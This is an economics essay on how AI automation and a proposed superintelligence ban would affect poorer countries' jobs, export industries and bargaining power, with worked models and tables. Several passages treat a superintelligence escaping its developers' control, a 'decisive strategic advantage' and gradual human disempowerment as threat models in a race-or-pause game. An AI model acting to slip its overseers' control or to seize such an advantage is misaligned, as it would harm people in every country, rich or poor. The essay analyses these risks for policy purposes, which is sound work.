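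India's software companies and the Philippines' call centres export labour without shipping goods. Fewer poor people can get these jobs than factory jobs. A woman who left school at 12 can learn to sew in a few weeks but can't discuss a mortgage in English with an American bank's customer. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Poor people gain from such services mainly when the workers spend their wages locally, support relatives or pay taxes.

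### When a robot undercuts a low wage

Suppose a garment takes an hour of labour. A factory abroad pays $1 for that hour, and shipping and delay add $1.50, for a total of $2.50. A robot near the customer would also take an hour, and materials cost the same in both places. Once the robot costs less than $2.50 an hour, the buyer saves money by having the robot make the garment.

The workers abroad could keep the order by accepting lower pay, but only up to a point. If the robot cost $2 an hour, they would have to work for 50 cents an hour. If it cost $1.40, they would lose the order even if they worked for nothing.

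Even before robots take any jobs, they can limit how far wages rise. The table shows the highest wage the foreign factory could pay without losing the order. In the last column, better training and equipment have halved the time its workers need.

| Cheapest way to make the garment near the customer | Highest hourly wage abroad | Highest wage if workers need half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at $15 an hour | $13.50 | $27.00 |
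| Robot at $4 an hour | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Robot at $2.50 an hour | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Robot at $2 an hour | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Robot at $1.50 an hour | Nothing | Nothing |

When foreign garment workers competed with people paid $15 an hour, their wages could rise more than thirteenfold before the work moved. If they competed with a robot that cost $4 an hour, they would keep their jobs, but their wages could rise only to $2.50 because delivering the garments from abroad costs $1.50 more. Learning to work faster would raise that limit, but only while the robot cost more than shipping. The foreign factory could buy robots too, but it would still pay the extra $1.50 for delivery.

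Distance doesn't protect call centres from automated competitors. If an agent costs $5 an hour and a call takes six minutes, the call costs 50 cents. Software that handled it equally well for 10 cents would replace the agent unless customers would pay extra to speak to a person. A company can also replace a phone service much faster than it can build a factory.

### Factory jobs were disappearing before modern AI

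Manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises as a country develops, then falls as people spend more on services and factories need fewer workers. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) found that the fall now begins much earlier in a country's development. Rodrik compared each of 42 countries with itself over time, using data from around 1950 to 2012. After 2000, manufacturing's share of employment was 11.7 percentage points lower than it would have been in the 1950s at the same income and population.

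Since 1990, countries have reached their peak share of factory jobs at about a third of the income that earlier industrialisers had at their peak. Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked at around $14,000 a person in 1990 dollars, while India and many African countries seem to have peaked at around $700. In a separate set of 40 mostly rich countries, low-skilled jobs accounted for nearly all of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment between 1995 and 2009.

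Better technology within a poor country does not explain its losses. In Rodrik's model, a country too small to affect world prices gains factory jobs, as a share of all jobs, when this sum is positive:

change in the relative world price of manufactures + productivity growth in its factories − productivity growth in the rest of its economy.

If a country's factories become 4 per cent more productive each year and the rest of its economy 2 per cent, manufacturing's share of jobs grows as long as prices hold steady. If the relative price of manufactures falls by 3 per cent a year, the fall outweighs the factories' 2-point lead in productivity growth and the share shrinks. A country can therefore lose factory jobs because foreign factories have become more efficient. Cheap robots in rich countries would push prices down further.

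Asia largely escaped the decline in manufacturing, as did countries elsewhere that were already strong exporters of manufactured goods. Rodrik thinks trade did more than technology to cause the decline in other developing countries. An Ethiopian shoe factory that can't match Chinese prices would still struggle under a ban on superintelligence.

### How a richer world could make a poor country poorer

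Korinek and Stiglitz argue that labour-saving technology could leave some poorer countries worse off in absolute terms, and not only further behind. In their model, a poor country owns no capital and sells only labour-intensive goods. Rich countries combine these with capital, which includes machines and skills, to produce everything people consume. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is the world's labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Workers receive the rest, so the wage is (1 − α)Y/L. An innovation that lets capital do more of the work raises α. This has two effects on workers, because output grows but their share of it shrinks.

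Suppose the world has three units of capital for each worker and capital's share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Output per worker rises 12 per cent, from 1.55 to 1.73, while the wage falls 7 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.87. The poor country earns its income by selling labour, so it becomes 7 per cent poorer while the world becomes richer. If it imports food and its people already live near subsistence, some may go hungry.

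The result depends on how much capital the world has. With ten units of capital per worker, the same innovation would raise the wage by 5 per cent, because output would grow by more than labour's share fell. Whether a country gains also depends on how much capital it owns. In the example with three units, countries with less than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker lose, and the rest gain. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may have developed far enough to gain.

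They also point out that the losses could be temporary. The innovation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital raises wages. In the example, investment would continue until there were about 5.8 units of capital per worker, and the wage would then be 30 per cent higher than at the start. But that could take decades, and garment workers who lose their jobs would need an income in the meantime.

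Wages might never recover if land, minerals or other resources that people can't produce more of were scarce enough. Low-skilled workers could also lose permanently if skilled workers captured the gains. Superintelligence most resembles the case in which machines are perfect substitutes for people. No employer would then pay a worker more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. All the long-run gains would go to the owners of land and other scarce resources, so a family with two hectares might become richer but a landless labourer would not.

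Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that all this is a theoretical possibility. They also describe technologies that make workers more useful, as microscopes and thermometers did. Their model therefore can't establish whether AI will impoverish poor countries, but it does show that the world can get richer without every country getting richer.

### Jobs AI could do and jobs it has taken

Many forecasts rely on exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could do. Researchers divide each occupation into tasks, ask experts or a language model how well AI could perform each one, and combine the answers. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) uses this method to estimate that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. Generative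 AI could also make workers substantially more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7 per cent in the richer one.

These figures do not measure job losses. The World Bank warns that the scores don't account for obstacles to using AI, rely partly on judgement and describe tasks as they are now, so they leave out new kinds of work and what AI may be able to do later. They also leave out indirect effects on other workers. A man who sells tea outside a garment factory does a job AI can't do, but he loses his customers if the factory closes.

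A study of job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, which the World Bank cites, provides more direct evidence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, advertisements for work that AI could easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries. The fall elsewhere was small enough to be due to chance.

Losses in some places are larger than the average. World Bank researchers studied 196,202 firms in South Asia and found that ChatGPT's release reduced hiring for jobs at the 75th percentile of AI exposure by 1.6 per cent relative to jobs at the 25th. Multinational companies' local affiliates cut back more than local firms with no foreign customers, perhaps because they can move work between countries more easily. Monthly advertisements for the office jobs that AI could most easily take over fell by about 20 per cent. A study of China also found losses, especially in entry-level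 and highly paid jobs.

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment. A company can post fewer of them because fewer people are leaving, and most informal workers are not hired through them. American interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which hurt technology companies around the time ChatGPT appeared. The studies reduce this problem by comparing jobs with different exposure to AI, but the technology slump may have hit the most exposed jobs hardest for other reasons.

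### Hiring in India and the Philippines

Indian software companies are still hiring, but slowly for an industry that used to recruit on a huge scale. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The five employ roughly 1.5 million people, so their workforce grew by about 1 per cent in six months.

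Data from Xpheno, a recruitment firm, suggest that headcount at major technology companies in India fell by 3 per cent in 2026, according to an October 2026 report in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi. Xpheno's figures concern IT and engineering staff, which may partly explain the difference.

The kind of IT work available is changing more clearly than the amount. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were replacing only some of the workers they laid off in software testing, maintenance and basic technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for specialised roles in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity was growing by about 16 per cent a year, although IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3 per cent. Many of the workers losing their jobs lack the skills for these specialised roles.

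Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that foreign customers are also using AI to bargain for steep price cuts and for fees based on results instead of hours worked. It adds that some have taken work back from Indian suppliers to do it themselves with AI, which is the service equivalent of moving a factory home. The suppliers have protected their profits so far. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that AI helped Tata Consultancy Services keep its operating margin at 24 per cent and Infosys at 21 per cent in the quarter to September. Companies can therefore stay profitable through a change that leaves fewer openings for new graduates.

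Philippine outsourcing is growing despite predictions that AI would destroy it. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). A contact-centre association reported 1.68 million full-time staff in June 2026, up 4 per cent (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026). The association has an interest in reporting good news, but its figure is consistent with other signs of growth.

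Job growth has slowed, however, while export revenue continues to rise, according to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The industry's main trade body has shifted its strategy from adding staff to emphasising AI skills and more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). That shift could help experienced staff but eliminate the entry-level jobs through which most people join the industry.

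Jobs can grow even while AI replaces labour, if lower prices raise demand enough. In a trial that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' output by 15 per cent. A call centre with that assistant could handle the same number of calls with 13 per cent fewer agents (1 − 1/1.15). If lower prices brought in 15 per cent more calls, it would need as many agents as before, and if they brought in 20 per cent more, it would need to hire. But extra calls create no jobs for agents if software can handle them without a person.

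So far, AI has slowed hiring and changed who gets hired, but it has not caused a collapse in either country. This is reassuring about the models companies were using by 2025, but less so about the latest ones. An agent that can finish a day's programming by itself threatens more of an Indian software company's work than a chatbot that suggests lines of code does, and large companies often take years to reorganise around a new tool.

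### Robots and the return of factories

Robots have taken work from poorer countries in some industries and created it in others. The economist Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015, especially among machine operators with little education. Mexican workers had been doing jobs that American companies could now automate at home. But the World Bank economists Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots also bought more from poorer countries. Robots lowered these industries' costs, so they produced more and needed more parts.

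These findings are compatible. Robots that make cars cheaper can create work for a Mexican wiring factory, until robots can assemble the wiring too. More capable robots leave fewer tasks for workers abroad, so past gains are a weak guide to what superintelligence would do.

Clothing has been hard to automate because cloth bends and slips. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, but in 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Moving production home can therefore fail even for a rich company with a strong reason to try, though Adidas tried before the recent advances in AI.

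The World Bank considers how far AI might spread into manual work by 2035. In its moderate scenario, 2.5 per cent of the occupations that AI cannot yet affect become exposed each year, and exposure reaches 25 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. In its advanced scenario, breakthroughs in robotics raise the yearly rate to 10 per cent, and more than half of jobs become exposed. Many of the additional exposed jobs are in factories and on farms. On current exposure scores, countries such as Ethiopia and Vietnam specialise in the export work least exposed to AI.

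A seamstress in Dhaka can lose her job because a factory in Ohio buys robots, even if Bangladesh is slow to adopt them. The World Bank concludes that the speed at which poorer countries adopt AI will matter more for them than technical progress, which therefore fits exporters poorly, though it is plausible for a Kenyan shop or an Indian hospital.

### What poorer countries could gain

Automation abroad would make many imports cheaper. If a family spends 10 per cent of its income on imported manufactures and their price halves, it saves 5 per cent of its income, and it gains overall if its own work is safe. But if a daughter's factory wage provides 40 per cent of the family's income and she loses her job, cheaper shirts and phones make up for only a small part of the lost wage. Cheaper imports would therefore benefit farmers and traders the most and the families of displaced workers the least.

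AI could also help small firms sell abroad. A furniture maker in Ghana could use it to answer customers in French, prepare customs forms and design a catalogue. The World Bank cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040. More trade raises poor people's wages only if it uses their labour. Some studies find that AI sends more service work to poorer countries, some find no effect, and others find losses on online freelancing platforms.

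New kinds of exports are already appearing. The World Bank examined about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72 per cent adapted existing technology for other businesses. *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work* (Punit, 2026) reports that Indian software companies hope to earn money by installing and maintaining AI for American clients. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, also supply about a third of the world's exports of chips, electronics and other goods that AI depends on. If a ban sharply reduced spending on data centres, some of the factories that make these goods would lose orders.

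Most poor people work in neither factories nor offices. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. AI barely affects work such as growing millet or repairing shoes, but layoffs in export industries could still lower these workers' earnings. Rodrik describes African migrants crowding into petty trade because cities offer few factory jobs. If laid-off workers joined them, more people would compete for the same customers.

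Many poor people hope to leave farming and informal work. When a planned factory never opens, a farmer may lose no income, but his daughter loses the chance of a job that might have paid three times as much.

### How much of this a ban would stop

A ban protects only the jobs that superintelligence would eliminate and permitted AI would not. Suppose a town has 1,000 export jobs, and permitted AI and ordinary robots would eliminate 400 of them over the next 15 years. If superintelligence would raise the number of jobs lost to 900, the ban saves 500. If permitted AI and robots would eliminate 800 instead of 400, the ban saves 100.

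The kinds of export work differ greatly in how much a ban would protect them.

| Work | What could replace the workers | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls and simple coding | AI models already in use | Little, unless it also prohibited those models |
| Accounting, design and harder programming | Better models short of superintelligence | Depends on where the law set its threshold |
| Sewing and assembly | Cheaper, more dexterous robots | Specialised robots would stay lawful, but superintelligence could not design better ones |
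| Nearly all paid work | Superintelligence with capable robots | Prevents this for as long as the ban holds |

The call centres have the least to gain from a ban. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let companies keep using existing models, so an American bank could still replace its agents in Manila. The treaty's cap on training might delay models that could handle the hardest calls, but engineers could still connect existing models to more of the bank's systems. A ban might also speed up this automation if investors who could no longer fund superintelligence put their money into permitted AI.

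The bill from Sanders and Casar would protect more of these jobs if courts read it broadly enough to outlaw today's best models. An American law could protect them without a treaty because many of the customers are American. But it would have to stop companies from using the models through suppliers abroad, or a bank could send its calls to a foreign firm that used them. A law that broad would also deprive clinics and small businesses in poorer countries of useful tools.

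A ban could help garment workers more than call centre workers. Existing software can't sew a shirt, and many of the remaining problems involve robotic hands, sensors and handling soft materials. A superintelligence might solve them within a few years, while human engineers could need decades. Factories also employ more people with little schooling than call centres do, so a ban would best protect the export jobs most useful to the very poor. But nobody knows how quickly engineers using permitted AI will improve robots, and a breakthrough in the first year of a ban would remove most of this benefit.

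Suppose the average person in a country earns $1,000 a year, and incomes would grow through exports by 5 per cent a year with no further automation, by 3 per cent with the AI that a ban would permit, and by 2 per cent with superintelligence and no help from abroad. After 15 years, the average income would be $2,079, $1,558 or $1,346 respectively. The ban would preserve $212 of the $733 in annual income that automation would otherwise cost each person, or 29 per cent.

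A ban would also give up the growth that superintelligence might bring, which could pay for transfers worth more than the lost wages. Giving $212 a year to each of the 824 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $175 billion, a tiny sum for a world several times richer. If poor people could count on this money, they would have little reason to want a ban to protect their jobs. But wages are more secure than transfers in one way, because an employer who needs the work has a reason to keep paying for it.

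A temporary ban could have lasting benefits if a country used the time to build up capital and skills. In the example based on Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a country gains from labour-saving technology once it has more than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker. Vietnam, which already makes phones and electronics, could use a 15-year ban to add to its capital and skills. Malawi has few export factories, and Rodrik's findings suggest that many countries like it were losing their chance to industrialise before anyone proposed a ban. Without new investment in its factories, schools and power supply, Malawi could be almost as exposed to automation when the ban ended as when it began.

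## How poorer states could lose bargaining power

Poorer countries would lose bargaining power as well as wages if machines replaced the labour they export. An American clothing company that depends on factories in Bangladesh has a reason to care about that country's ports, tariffs and political stability, and the Bangladeshi government can use that interest when it negotiates with the United States. If robots in Ohio sewed the shirts, Bangladesh would have less to offer in return for trade access, visas or medicines.

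A state's loss of influence matters to its poor citizens only if the government used that influence partly for their benefit. Citizens can also lose influence over a state that is getting richer.

### How outside options shape a deal

An outside option is what a party to a negotiation can get without a deal. A government with a good outside option can refuse a poor offer, and its position is stronger still if the other side would do badly without a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that, under a few conditions of fairness and consistency, two negotiators should choose the deal that maximises the product of what each gains beyond its outside option.

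Suppose a poorer state would earn 40 without trade and a richer state would earn 100. Trade adds 20 to their joint income. If the poorer state receives x of the 20, the product of the two states' gains is x × (20 − x), which is largest when x = 10. Each state then gains 10, so the poorer state ends up with 50 and the richer state with 110.

The richer state then builds machines that do nearly all the work it used to buy abroad. Its income without trade rises to 118, so trade adds only 2. The poorer state's diplomats negotiate as well as before and still get half of what trade adds, but that half is now 1 instead of 10, so the state's income falls from 50 to 41.

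Great need weakens a negotiator further. Suppose the poorer state would have an income of only 5 units without trade and values each doubling of its income equally, while the richer state values each additional unit equally. Under Nash's rule, the poorer state then gets about 8 of the original 20 units, because it has more to fear if the talks fail. Competition between buyers strengthens the seller. If China and the United States would each gain 20 from the same mine, its owner could let them bid against each other and get nearly all of the 20.

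### What poorer states can offer or withhold

Superintelligence would weaken labour more than any other asset poorer states bargain with. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) warn that losing the advantage of cheap labour would make countries with already limited bargaining power even more dependent.

Even now, access to their customers gives the poorest countries little leverage. Based on World Bank figures, people in extreme poverty account for less than 1 per cent of the world's consumption. Companies might still want these customers if AI made it almost free to serve each additional one, but layoffs would leave some of these customers with less to spend.

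Minerals could become more valuable because robots, batteries and power lines need metal. The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies about three quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries, and on 30 November 2026 it suspended all cobalt exports to push up the price, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026). Congo also has two eager buyers. China is its main minerals partner, and an agreement signed in December 2025 gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain projects.

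Congo's earlier restrictions show how much such leverage can achieve. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of Congo's main cobalt product more than quadrupled after the country first halted exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price then almost halved as recycled cobalt came onto the market and buyers worried about weak demand. Congo shipped 61,441 tons in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. Selling 42 per cent as much at a little over twice the old price brings in roughly the same revenue as before. Congo can sell the remaining cobalt later, but a long ban would help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, win Congo's customers. The new ban also covers people who dig cobalt by hand, so some very poor Congolese will lose income while their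 government bargains.

Votes in international bodies can be worth money. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent while it holds a rotating seat on the United Nations Security Council. Poorer states would keep their UN votes in a world with superintelligence, but a state that could use it to get its way without UN approval would pay less for those votes. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, so growth concentrated in a few countries could eventually reduce every other country's share. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle in AI policy in which investment brings influence over the rules, which attracts more investment.

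Some poorer states can use their location to bargain. The United States agreed in 2014 to pay Djibouti about $63 million a year for a military base, and in 2023 the European Union promised Tunisia €105 million to help control migration. Long-range drones and satellites could make some bases unnecessary, and automated surveillance could replace some border cooperation. But if automation destroyed jobs in North Africa, more people might try to reach Europe, and Tunisia's help could become more valuable.

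Cooperation on disease is harder to replace, because laboratories need samples and genetic data from the place where an outbreak starts. African governments used that need to win a promise of vaccines and medicines in the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement* reports that participating manufacturers would make at least 20 per cent of their pandemic products available to WHO for low- and middle-income countries. But the Pan American Health Organization notes that states can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing samples and benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Poorer countries have therefore received no vaccines under the agreement so far.

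| What poorer states offer or can withhold | What could lower its value | What could raise or preserve its value | Likely effect of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Machines do the work for less | Some customers prefer people | Much weaker |
| Markets | Layoffs reduce spending | Serving another customer costs little | Weaker |
| Minerals | Substitutes, recycling and new mines | Demand for robots, batteries and power lines | Dearer at first, then uncertain |
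| Votes | Powerful states act without approval | Each state keeps its UN vote | Unchanged in law, perhaps worth less |
| Military bases | Long-range drones and satellites | Great powers compete for locations | Somewhat weaker |
| Help with migration | Automated borders | More people try to leave | Uncertain |
| Help with disease | Laboratories need fewer samples | Faster vaccines make early warning more useful | Largely unchanged |

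As with export jobs, a ban would preserve only the leverage that permitted AI would not destroy.

### Military and intelligence superiority

If machines make a poorer state's exports worthless, it loses what it gained from trade but keeps whatever it could produce alone. In the example, its income cannot fall below 40 unless the richer state can use force. Suppose the richer state could wreck the poorer state's ports and power stations, cutting its income without a deal from 40 to 30, at a cost to itself of 1. The richer state's own income without a deal would then be 117. A deal that keeps the peace still gives the two states 160 between them, which is 13 more than they would have without one. Half of that gain brings the poorer state's income to 36.5, less than the 40 it would have had with no contact between the two countries.

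Rich countries could already destroy most poor countries' ports. They often hold back because a war would kill their own soldiers, anger their voters and risk intervention by a rival power. Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons weaken the first two restraints. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the third could disappear. Some strategists think that a country that alone had powerful AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way on everything indefinitely, perhaps even against states with nuclear weapons. Other governments might fear that it would use this advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling".

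A monopoly on force would also weaken states that nobody wanted to attack. Congo gets better terms because China and the United States both want its minerals. If one of them could exclude the other from Africa, Congo would face a single buyer.

A government with superior AI could hurt a poorer state without threatening force. Negotiators usually split the gains from a deal, partly because neither knows how little the other would accept. If a trade deal would add 20 in total and the poorer state would have 40 without it, a government whose AI could read that state's messages and predict its decisions might offer it 40.1 and keep the other 19.9. The poorer state would lose most of its share of the gains even if its labour were as valuable as ever.

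A ban would reduce these dangers but not remove them, because armies and spy agencies already use AI that would probably stay legal. Abungu and colleagues worry most about wars inside poorer countries, where foreign governments already supply drones and other weapons to factions they favour. Cheap autonomous drones could harm a farmer in Sudan long before any country had a decisive advantage.

### When governments need their people less

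So far the example has treated a state as one person with one income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider the bargain between governments and their citizens. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because productive people bring in taxes or profits, and because neglected people may vote a government out or overthrow it. AI that replaced labour would weaken both reasons.

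Suppose a government spends $1,000 on a girl's schooling and her higher earnings later bring it $1,500 in tax. Even a selfish government would pay for the school. If machines made her skills nearly worthless and the extra tax were only $200, a government would pay only if it cared about her or feared how her parents would react.

Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with valuable oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil needs wells and a port, but not a literate population. A government funded by taxes from AI companies or fees from foreign data centres might not need a literate population either. Even payments meant to share AI's benefits could make a government less dependent on its people if the money went to the treasury rather than to citizens.

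Resource income doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and were very poor in the 1970s, and both received a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. Oman's ruler expanded public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

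Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt explain why some autocrats in the Gulf built welfare states. Norway avoided the resource curse because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that either the threat of revolt or good institutions would help most countries after superintelligence. Few have institutions like Norway's, and a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear a revolt.

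Fear of revolt probably protects the poorest people more than their taxes do. A subsistence farmer in Niger pays little tax, so her government would lose little revenue if machines replaced her. But to put down a revolt, rulers need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to attack their neighbours. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army declined to suppress mass protests, and the prime minister fled the country. Abungu and colleagues argue that autocrats may prefer to use AI for repression because machines are less likely to disobey out of conscience or stage a coup. They add that courts, data protection laws and independent organisations in poorer countries are often too weak to prevent this.

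Similar reasoning lies behind "gradual disempowerment", people's slow loss of influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, takes the idea from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who described it in 2025. This loss could happen without anyone seizing power. Governments respond to people partly because they depend on them, and would become less responsive as that dependence ended. The paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It weakens its case by falsely claiming that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

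*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners of capital, and if they did, people could tax them. Economic power might therefore become concentrated among a few people, but it would stay with humans. This is a good reply to the fear that AI itself will end up in charge, but it offers little comfort to a landless labourer in Bihar, who owns almost no capital and has no vote in the countries where most of the owners live.

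*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, even though the disruption they describe might cause economic and political systems to collapse. A ban would deliberately interrupt that progress, but surveillance systems and other permitted AI could still make a government less dependent on its people.

### Bypassed instead of exploited

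Poor people could lose influence in world markets as well as at home. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that as AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance, supply chains and public spending, they will favour people whose records they can check. The researchers call someone economically invisible if these systems cannot reliably verify her identity, her transactions, the quality of what she produces or the risk of dealing with her.

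A woman who grows maize in Malawi and sells it for cash might have no records that a lender's AI could read. If the lender turns her down, she can't buy fertiliser, so she sells less and has even less to show the next lender. This could happen while people still want her maize and no robot can grow it, which is why Lechuga López and Lara think exclusion could come well before full automation.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, location stops mattering because everyone has access to expert advice and good services. In the worst, rich regions need neither the labour nor the markets of poor ones, and poor people are "not exploited, they are bypassed". Colonial rulers were brutal, but they depended on the people they ruled. An economy run by machines might need only a poor region's land and minerals, which it could extract with hardly any local workers. They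 consider a middle course most plausible, in which present inequalities deepen and exclusion gradually comes to seem normal. Rich people in poor countries would remain connected to the world economy in any case.

No experiment has yet tested this hypothesis about how AI might be used. Human lenders also turn away people without records, and AI might exclude more of them or fewer. Mobile money has given millions of Kenyans a payment history, and an AI that could assess a field from a photograph or interview a farmer in Chichewa might lend to someone a bank clerk would refuse.

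Unlike exploitation, being bypassed can also do only limited harm. If the rest of the world ignored a region, its people could still farm and trade with each other, just as the poorer state in the example keeps its income of 40. For many of the poorest, that would mean continued poverty rather than a new disaster. They would be worse off if outsiders wanted their land for mines, solar panels or data centres and no longer needed their cooperation to get it.

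### Whether great powers might choose a ban without them

Poor countries can't stop the United States or China from building superintelligence, but those two might stop for their own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between two states, each of which races or pauses. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence.

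A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if W is 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own system but is less likely to win. The payoffs also depend on how far apart the two states are and how uncertain the technology is.

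The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, assuming that the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is fairly low. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
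| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause. When C is 5, each wants to pause if the other will, so the result depends on trust. When C is 10, each would pause even if the other raced. The thresholds between these outcomes are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, they would fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage. If one state has a large lead, another stable outcome can be that the leader pauses while the laggard races.

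Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a great power's own interests if its leaders fear losing control enough. They argue that this fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. That evidence shows that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that either government puts C above 1.6. The researchers acknowledge that competition still dominates.

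The pause in the model differs from a permanent ban because one of the two states still eventually wins. The model also omits the deaths that would occur during the pause. It therefore supports at most a careful, temporary moratorium.

Poorer states do not appear in the game, although a loss of control could kill their people too. A state that would benefit equally whichever side won, and would lose nothing by waiting, would always prefer a joint pause because it removes the risk. The great powers could give it that protection without asking for its consent or offering it anything. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to future work and expect additional competitors to make a stable pause less likely.

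### What could preserve some leverage

Competition among suppliers of superintelligence would help poorer countries as buyers. If American and Chinese companies sold similar systems, Ghana could choose the cheaper one and switch if its supplier made political demands. But competition would not restore demand for Ghanaian labour, and it would make it cheaper for employers to replace workers. Competition would also end if the first developer of superintelligence stopped others from building it.

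Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 could give poorer states an alternative even if there were only one leading supplier. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them and nobody can easily take them back. Suppose a closed system would be worth 20 to Ghana and an open model 16. The closed system's owner could charge at most 4 more than it would cost Ghana to run the open model. With no open model, the owner could charge up to 20.

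Open models protect Ghana less the further they fall behind the best closed system. If that system were a superintelligence worth 1,000, an open model worth 16 would hardly restrain its price. Developers could also stop publishing their models, and governments might forbid them to release one that could help someone build a biological weapon. To run open models, Ghana would still need chips and electricity, which other countries could withhold. A ban that halted the leading companies but let people keep using published models could keep the gap between open and closed models small for a time.

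Countries with scarce minerals could gain more by acting together. Suppose a buyer would lose 4 if one of two suppliers refused to sell, because the other could nearly replace it, but would lose 40 if both refused. If the buyer and suppliers split the avoided loss equally, a supplier bargaining alone gets 2, while two bargaining together get 20, or 10 each. But each would be tempted to sell secretly while the other held out, as Indonesia could profit from Congo's ban. Superintelligence might also invent substitutes quickly, and even without it, manufacturers have moved many electric cars to cobalt-free batteries.

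### Living on another country's goodwill

A very rich power might help a poorer state without being forced to, so the poorer state could become much richer even after losing nearly all its bargaining power. Suppose superintelligence raised the rich power's income to 100,000, and it gave the poorer state 100 a year. The gift would cost the rich power a thousandth of its income and raise the poorer state's income from 41 to 141, almost three times what it had when its labour was valuable.

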